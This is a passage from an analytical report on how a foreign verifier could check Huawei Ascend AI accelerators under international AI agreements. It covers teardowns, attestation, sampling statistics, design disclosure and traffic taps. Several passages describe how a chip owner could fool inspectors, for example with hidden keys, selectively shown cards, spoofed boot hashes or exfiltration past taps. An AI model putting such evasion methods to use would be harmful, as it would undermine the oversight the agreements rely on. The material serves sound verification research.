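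Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) notes that Chinese law doesn't normally treat a summons as a penalty. The next day, in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), a Chinese government adviser still spoke of what would follow "if" Nvidia's chips had backdoor risks. Both accounts date from the first two days of the dispute, so they can't establish whether Nvidia handed over the requested material or whether the regulator later produced technical evidence. The dispute did not drive Nvidia out of the Chinese market, but IDC's shipment figures for 2026 don't show how many of its chips were H20s.

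China had advantages that a foreign verifier of Ascend lacks. It could get as many H20s as it wanted, and Nvidia risked losing a large business if it refused to answer China's questions. Yet China's public case relied on what other people had said about Nvidia's chips. The regulator may have had better evidence that it kept secret, and a foreign government might likewise have secret evidence about Ascend.

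For Ascend, the H20 dispute suggests the opposite lesson from the British reports. An assessor who expects bad faith may treat every unexplained feature as a threat and understate the chip's security. Such an assessor could see threats in many features of the Ascend driver, including the commands for revoking credentials and for reading the date a chip was first switched on, though both have ordinary uses.

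### Whether a verifier needs as much

A defender of attestation could reply that a verifier needs to examine less than a telecoms regulator does. HCSEC had to look for any flaw in dozens of large products that might let an attacker read traffic or shut down a network, and in 2018 it reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. A verifier who wants to know which chip is running which firmware can ignore most of the code and examine only the parts that start the chip, measure its firmware, protect its keys and sign the report, together with any code that counts the chip's work.

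The British experience partly supports this argument. Once HCSEC and Huawei concentrated on particular products, they matched eight builds, so matching a small piece of accelerator firmware to its source should be feasible if Huawei cooperates. The HCSEC Oversight Board stressed that such a match "in no way" provides assurance about quality or security. That would disappoint a regulator, but a verifier could accept some clumsy code as long as the firmware's reports are accurate.

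Some failures would also matter less to an inspector. A telecoms regulator has to prevent equipment from stopping, while an inspector could treat a chip that stops reporting as a failed inspection. Most of the leaks Gu and colleagues found in the H100 would matter more to a customer with secret data than to an inspector checking which firmware was running.

But the remaining code would have to withstand a stronger attacker. The NCSC took some comfort from the design of British operators' networks, which kept most outsiders from reaching vulnerable equipment. An owner under inspection, by contrast, would have the accelerator in its own building. One flaw in the signing code could let the owner produce false reports, and the owner would have no reason to disclose it.

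The British board could offer even limited assurance only because HCSEC knew the defects in Huawei's equipment fairly well and the NCSC could, as a last resort, direct Huawei to fix them. A foreign verifier working from teardowns and public documents would have neither that knowledge nor that authority.

A verifier also has to examine hardware that a software evaluation can skip. Matching the firmware to its source code would not cover the boot ROM unless Huawei also supplied the ROM's source code and someone read the ROM's contents from a die to compare them. Even a match would not rule out changes to the surrounding circuits.

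## How much confidence the combined evidence gives

The British oversight board could sum up its confidence in Huawei's telecoms equipment in a sentence each year. No comparable body exists for Chinese accelerators, so a verifier has to combine the evidence itself. The table rates how well each kind of evidence can answer the five questions, assuming the analyst has it. That assumption is generous, because no netlist of a Chinese accelerator seems to be public, and test reports under the Chinese standard may never be published.

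| Evidence | Is the feature present? | Is it switched on? | Is it soundly built? | Who holds its keys? | Is it the same in every unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teardown of package and process | none: too coarse to show single circuits | none: does not cover fuses | none: does not cover boot code | none: a copied key leaves no mark | weak: can find a second version but not exclude one |
| Imaging of the circuits | strong: shows the boot ROM | weak: some fuses are hard to read | weak: can expose mistakes but not exclude them | none: shows a key's hash, not its holder | weak: destroys every unit it covers |
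| Drivers and firmware packages | weak: often only a function's name | weak: names settings without their values | weak: readable code may lack a check | weak: a built-in root certificate suggests who signs | none: one package serves many units |
| Vendors' papers and manuals | weak: often name no chip | weak: describe intended settings | none: offer claims without test results | weak: may name the certificate issuer | none: describe a design, not the units |
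| Filings and patents | weak: a patent may never reach a product | none: investors don't ask | weak: a patent may reveal a flawed design | weak: a patent may describe the plan | none: concern no particular unit |
| Full test report under the Chinese standard | strong: the tester tries the feature | strong: for the tested unit | weak: attack tests are optional | none: the standard doesn't ask | weak: the vendor usually picks the samples |
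| Source code read with the vendor's help | strong: the code contains the check | weak: settings can vary by unit | strong: finds flaws that outsiders miss | weak: depends on the vendor's answers | weak: shipped software may not match |
| Altered firmware tried on one card | weak: a refusal has several possible causes | strong: a card that runs it has no effective check | weak: tries one kind of attack | none: shows only that the tester has no key | none: covers one card |

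The columns for keys and uniformity contain no strong marks. Most of the strong marks in the other columns depend on the vendor's help or on destroying a chip.

Public evidence is strongest on who made a part, a question the table leaves out. Every transistor carries traces of the foundry that made it, so a single die contains billions of copies of the evidence.

A factory that keeps a copy of a chip's key leaves the chip unchanged, so even a perfect image of the die would not reveal the copy. Uniformity across chips is hard to establish because it concerns units that nobody has examined. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, write that there is no known way to prove two chips identical, and no known way to image an advanced chip's transistors without destroying it.

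### Combining clues about one chip

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to work out how much weak clues should change their minds. They multiply the odds that a statement is true by how likely the new evidence would be if the statement were true, divided by how likely it would be if the statement were false. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for a real Ascend. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a chip enforces secure boot itself, instead of leaving the check to an installer on the host.

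1. The vendor publishes a paper claiming that the chip does. The analyst thinks the vendor would be 95 percent likely to publish this if it were true, and 60 percent likely if it were false, perhaps because the paper describes a planned product. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.60 = 1.58. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.58 to 1, which is a probability of about 61 percent.
2. The analyst alters a firmware file and tries to install it, and the card refuses. A chip with secure boot would refuse 98 percent of the time. A chip without it might still refuse 30 percent of the time, because a checksum or the installer blocked the file. The ratio is 0.98 / 0.30 = 3.27. The odds become 5.17 to 1, or about 84 percent.

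If the card had run the altered firmware, the ratio would have been 0.02 / 0.70, and the analyst's belief would have fallen from 61 percent to about 4 percent. So this test can nearly refute the claim but can support it only moderately.

A more careful test would help more than extra documents. If the analyst corrected the checksums and wrote the file directly to the card's flash memory, a chip without secure boot might reject the file only 5 percent of the time. A rejection would then raise the analyst's confidence that the chip has secure boot to about 97 percent.

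The result also depends on the analyst's initial confidence. With the original numbers, an analyst who began at 20 percent would end at 56, and one who began at 80 would end at 95. Two honest analysts could therefore see the same evidence about an Ascend chip and still disagree about whether to rely on the chip.

Suppose a second document repeats the vendor's claim. If its writer relied on the first paper, the second document would be just as likely to appear whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the analyst should stay at about 61 percent before the test. An analyst who mistook the document for independent confirmation would move to 71 percent before the test and 89 percent after it.

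This mistake is easy to make with Ascend. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, lists Huawei among the chip designers that have implemented or announced versions of confidential computing. Its reference for Huawei is the 2024 paper by Dhar and colleagues, which describes a research prototype on the original Ascend 910. The RAND paper therefore adds no evidence on this point beyond what Dhar and colleagues reported.

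The 84 percent also covers only one question about one chip. If an analyst reached 84 percent on each of the five questions, and the answers were independent, the chance that all five were favourable would be 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42 percent. The answers probably aren't independent, since a vendor that is careful with one feature may be careful with the others. That correlation would raise the combined chance, but not above 84 percent. No public evidence justifies anything close to 84 percent for the questions about keys and uniformity.

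### Counting matching units

To test whether all units of a model match, a verifier can examine *n* units drawn at random. If a share *p* of all units deviates from the rest, the chance that none of the *n* units deviates is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. If the verifier finds no deviating units and that chance is below 5 percent, the verifier can rule out a share as large as *p* with 95 percent confidence.

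If a laboratory takes apart three 910Cs and finds them identical, it still cannot exclude, at 95 percent confidence, that up to 63 percent of 910Cs are different. If 63 percent were different, the chance of drawing three matching units would be 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 0.05. The verifier needs 299 matching units to lower that limit below 1 percent.

The size of the population hardly affects these percentages, but it determines how many chips they represent. The last column of this illustrative table applies them to the 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

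| Random units, all matching | Largest deviating share not ruled out | Deviating chips among 430,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 272,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 41,000 |
| 299 | just under 1% | 4,300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 430 |

If one percent of the chips deviated, an owner could put all 4,300 of them in one data centre. That cluster would be large enough for what Baker and colleagues define as large-scale AI computing, the use of thousands of chips for several months. To hold the number of deviating chips below 1,000, the verifier would need about 1,290 matching units.

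The formula also assumes that the examination never misses a deviation. Puschner's blue team missed half of the replaced cells in the 28 nm chip. If an examination catches only half of the deviating units, 299 clean results rule out a deviating share of 2 percent or more, instead of 1 percent or more.

Imaging just one square millimetre of each of the 299 chips would take about 25 microscope-years, because at the speeds estimated earlier, one microscope needs about a month to image that area through all its layers. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by using instruments with many beams, scanning only the security module, or grinding each of several copies of the chip down to a different layer and imaging them all at once.

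The last method is limited as a test of whether chips are uniform. If the laboratory images one layer in each of 14 chips, it must assume the chips are alike when it combines the layers, and a single altered chip might look normal in the one layer examined.

### When someone else picks the samples

The 299-unit calculation also assumes that every unit is equally likely to be selected, which isn't true of units bought on the open market. Suppose Huawei gave a few state-run data centres cards with different signing keys, and none of those cards ever reached a reseller. A laboratory could buy 299 cards, find them identical, and still know nothing about the cards in those data centres.

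An owner under inspection can even choose which units the inspectors see. It could show them a room of unaltered cards and run the altered ones elsewhere. However many matching cards the inspectors saw, they could conclude only that the owner had at least that many unaltered cards.

To prevent this, the verifier has to draw the sample itself from a complete list of chips and take custody of each selected card before the owner can swap it. The verifier also needs a way to tell cards apart that doesn't depend on the vendor. Harack and colleagues mention sticking glitter to each unit and photographing it, a cheap method for registers that inspectors rarely update. The grains land in a random pattern that would be hard to reproduce. A verifier could use this on a 910C without trusting anything Huawei built into it.

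Compiling the complete list of chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's attempt to trace the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. The facilities it located housed only 15 percent of the 20.2 million. For now, a foreign verifier could probably draw a random sample of Chinese chips only from a list that China supplied, and China could leave chips off it.

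Random sampling also works only against cheating that needs many altered units. Harack and colleagues warn that it does not protect against attacks that need only one, such as a chip that sits inside a group of trusted chips and copies out their data. If one card among 430,000 were altered, a random sample of 299 would miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

Even a good sample can go out of date, because Huawei could sign new firmware the day after the inspectors leave and every card could install it. Baker and colleagues list several ways to show that approved firmware has stayed in place. A hardware counter could record any time the chip runs other firmware, the verifier could send queries at random times, or an electricity meter could show that the chip never restarted.

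However, these measures assume that the first code the chip runs is trustworthy. Malicious first-stage code could report the hash of a harmless version of itself. Baker and colleagues suggest removing a chip's layers and scanning the memory that holds this code, but that again requires the verifier to destroy sampled chips.

### Relying on the chip after a joint inspection

The proposals for verifying AI agreements differ mainly in how much they require the chip to do. Most focus on the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) presents a draft treaty, led by the two countries, that would limit the scale of AI training and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying their use. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major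 AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodo is an engineering firm that works on such tools.

One approach is to inspect the chips jointly at the start and rely on their signed reports afterwards. According to Baker and colleagues, the chip would need secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving traces, and a private key that its owner can't read or overwrite. The chip could then sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced a given model. To stop the owner from deleting an unfavorable certificate, the chip would keep a count of certificates in protected storage and report the signed count when the verifier sent a fresh challenge.

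The main argument for this approach is scale. Harack and colleagues point out that inspectors can check a data centre's hardware thoroughly once and return for spot checks, but can't keep inspecting millions of chips. Signed reports could fill the gaps. Baker and colleagues add that a chip has direct access to its own code and data, while outside instruments have to infer what it is doing. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, proposes making the mechanism fully open source and auditable, so that neither side would have to rely on a vendor's claims about it.

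Baker and colleagues also make the strongest case against relying on today's chips, arguing that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's trusted platform module despite its high security certification, so Huawei's claim that its boot firmware has passed certification doesn't establish that the firmware is secure. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

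Huawei may compare well with its competitors on hardware security modules, which the security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended. The original Ascend 910 probably has one, but that doesn't mean the module is any good. Baker and colleagues write that Nvidia's GPUs lack them, though the H100 does have a dedicated security processor for its start-up checks.

This approach fails for the 910B and 910C regardless of the quality of their circuits, because no public evidence shows that either chip can attest. Even a simple location check may need this ability. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it answers trusted servers nearby. The method relies on the chip's attestation, because otherwise another machine could answer in its place.

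The 950 may be able to attest, but a new generation takes time to displace the old one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new accelerators take more than a year to make up most of the world's stock. China's stock may take longer to turn over, since Huawei is still making 910Cs in large numbers.

Huawei would also normally decide which firmware its chips accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the vendor's key and give this authority to the verifier. Both generations of Huawei's management interface include a function for revoking credentials, but it is unclear from the name whether it covers the key that protects the firmware. If Huawei fixed that key in the fuses with no spare key, nobody could transfer the authority.

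China would object to proposals that go beyond reporting and have the chip refuse to work without a licence, because this is close to the remote shutdown that its internet regulator suspected in Nvidia's H20. Baker and colleagues offer a compromise in which a small set of the owner's chips would issue the licences while the verifier watched those chips' communications. The verifier would then know about every licence but couldn't block any.

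A government that only wants to control its own exports has an easier task. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that a mechanism that enforces one country's export controls need not be trusted internationally. Washington could require such a mechanism in Nvidia's chips because Nvidia is under US jurisdiction. It has no such power over Huawei, so anyone verifying Ascend chips depends on what Huawei agrees to.

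### Opening the design to inspectors

If the chip's reports aren't credible on their own, the verifier can insist on seeing how the chip works. Baker and colleagues set out four steps for each layer, from the circuits up to the operating system. The vendor discloses the design, the verifier confirms that real chips match it, experts search the design for weaknesses, and someone fixes or works around any they find.

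They pay unusual attention to the case in which the verifier distrusts the company that designed the chip. A backdoor in the disclosed design would survive any comparison between design and chip, and a dishonest designer causes three further problems:

- An open-source root of trust may be a decoy, present on the die but not connected to the parts that control the chip. Inspectors would have to trace the wires leading out of it.
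- The designer's reference hashes may be false. The two sides could create their own by emulating a compliant start-up together on a system that keeps the owner's code private.
- The chip may be faster than its published specification, which would let the owner do more computing than it declared.

The last problem matters for the Ascend 950 even if Huawei is honest, because its variants have different core counts and an inspector could miscalculate a data centre's capacity by relying on a product name. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the specification roughly by comparing the new device with known ones, or precisely by scanning the circuits.

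Harack and colleagues doubt that vendors would agree to disclosure on this scale. Companies and their governments regard the secrets in leading chip designs and manufacturing processes as vital, so the two sides would need a way to check production without revealing them. Baker and colleagues think disclosure may do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

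That argument is weaker in Huawei's case. American officials could learn far more about Huawei's suppliers from a layout file than from a teardown, and China blacklisted TechInsights within days of press reports on its 910C teardown. But Huawei opened its source code to British evaluators when it wanted to sell equipment in Britain, and it might do so again to keep access to something it valued.

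Supervised testing could produce the best evidence available on whether a feature works. Supervision could also help with keys, but only for new chips. Inspectors could watch each chip generate its own secret key at the factory, and the two sides could agree on who should sign its certificate. Nobody outside Huawei supervised this for the Ascends already in Chinese data centres. A verifier could not rule out copies of those chips' keys unless the chips could generate new ones, and no public evidence shows that they can.

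Harack and colleagues prefer to avoid inspecting finished advanced chips. They suggest that rival states develop verification hardware together, as American and Soviet teams did for nuclear weapons, or develop it in the open and pay large bounties to anyone who finds a flaw. This hardware could be simpler than an AI accelerator and therefore easier to inspect. The accelerator would stay unchanged inside a sealed enclosure, and the verification hardware would monitor the enclosure's connections.

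### Measuring from outside the chip

The sealed enclosure changes what the verifier needs to believe. If every wire in and out passes through equipment that both sides accept, the chip's own boot ROM matters much less. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft, makes the fullest case for this. It treats the United States and China as adversaries with the best hackers in the world, and recommends that the field strongly de-prioritise attempts to build an AI chip that both could trust. The proposed system works as follows:

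1. A passive optical splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers to a very simple device supplied by the verifier.
2. The device computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. The owner keeps the data itself.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the data that matches them.
4. An isolated system inside the owner's building re-runs the work and reports whether it followed the rules. Each side checks the result on computers that it trusts.

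Both sides must accept the splitters, but these contain no logic and are easy to inspect. Only one side needs to trust each of the other devices, because the other side checks its output.

This arrangement also solves the problem of chosen samples, at least for work that passes through the taps. The verifier already holds a hash of all that work, so the owner can't hide a suspicious job after learning which ones the verifier has picked. The arithmetic is the same as for the matching units, so 300 clean random checks would rule out a non-compliant share above 0.99 percent. The checks are much cheaper than imaging a die and don't destroy anything.

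The draft supports its distrust of silicon with the history of nuclear arms control, where researchers tried for three decades to build electronics both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It also calls Trojans that change only a transistor's doping nearly impossible to detect. That is fair for a whole accelerator, but Sugawara's team showed that such Trojans can be detected in a small circuit.

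Baker and colleagues list the practical difficulties of tapping accelerator traffic. A tap between an accelerator and its memory, or between individual accelerators, would require modifying some of the fastest connections in existence. Taps between servers are easier but reveal less, and one that stored everything could fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, though it could store a random sample instead.

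An owner might also try to get data past the taps, for instance by radio or through the power lines. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* suggests filters and jamming against this, and assumes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment at all times. A verifier who does not trust the chip therefore has to secure the building.

A simpler measure is to limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data. Training a large model across many chips requires far more communication than running one does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from use, and Amodo has built a prototype that applies them. Huawei might resist because fast links between chips are the main attraction of its super-nodes. The limits would also have to work on Huawei's own interconnect,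 which may behave differently from the hardware in the experiments.

Outside measurement suits the 910B and 910C best because it doesn't depend on security features that nobody has shown these chips to have. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that measures of this kind might cover chips without built-in security, but they call it an open question whether they cover every case.

The most serious objection is that taps monitor only the data centres where someone has installed them. The working draft states that its system fails if a government can help companies build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about, and it leaves that problem to others. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden capacity is the first part of an agreement to fail. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Below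 that, the smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

Proponents of tracking chips from the factory consider it feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Chinese accelerators are an exception because SMIC probably makes the Ascend 950, and China's CXMT is a possible source of memory. SMIC's factories are not secret, but a foreign verifier would need Beijing's consent to count the chips leaving them.

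Without that consent, outsiders would have to estimate production from teardowns, shipment figures and company filings. Published estimates of the number of 910B dies made by TSMC differed by almost a million.
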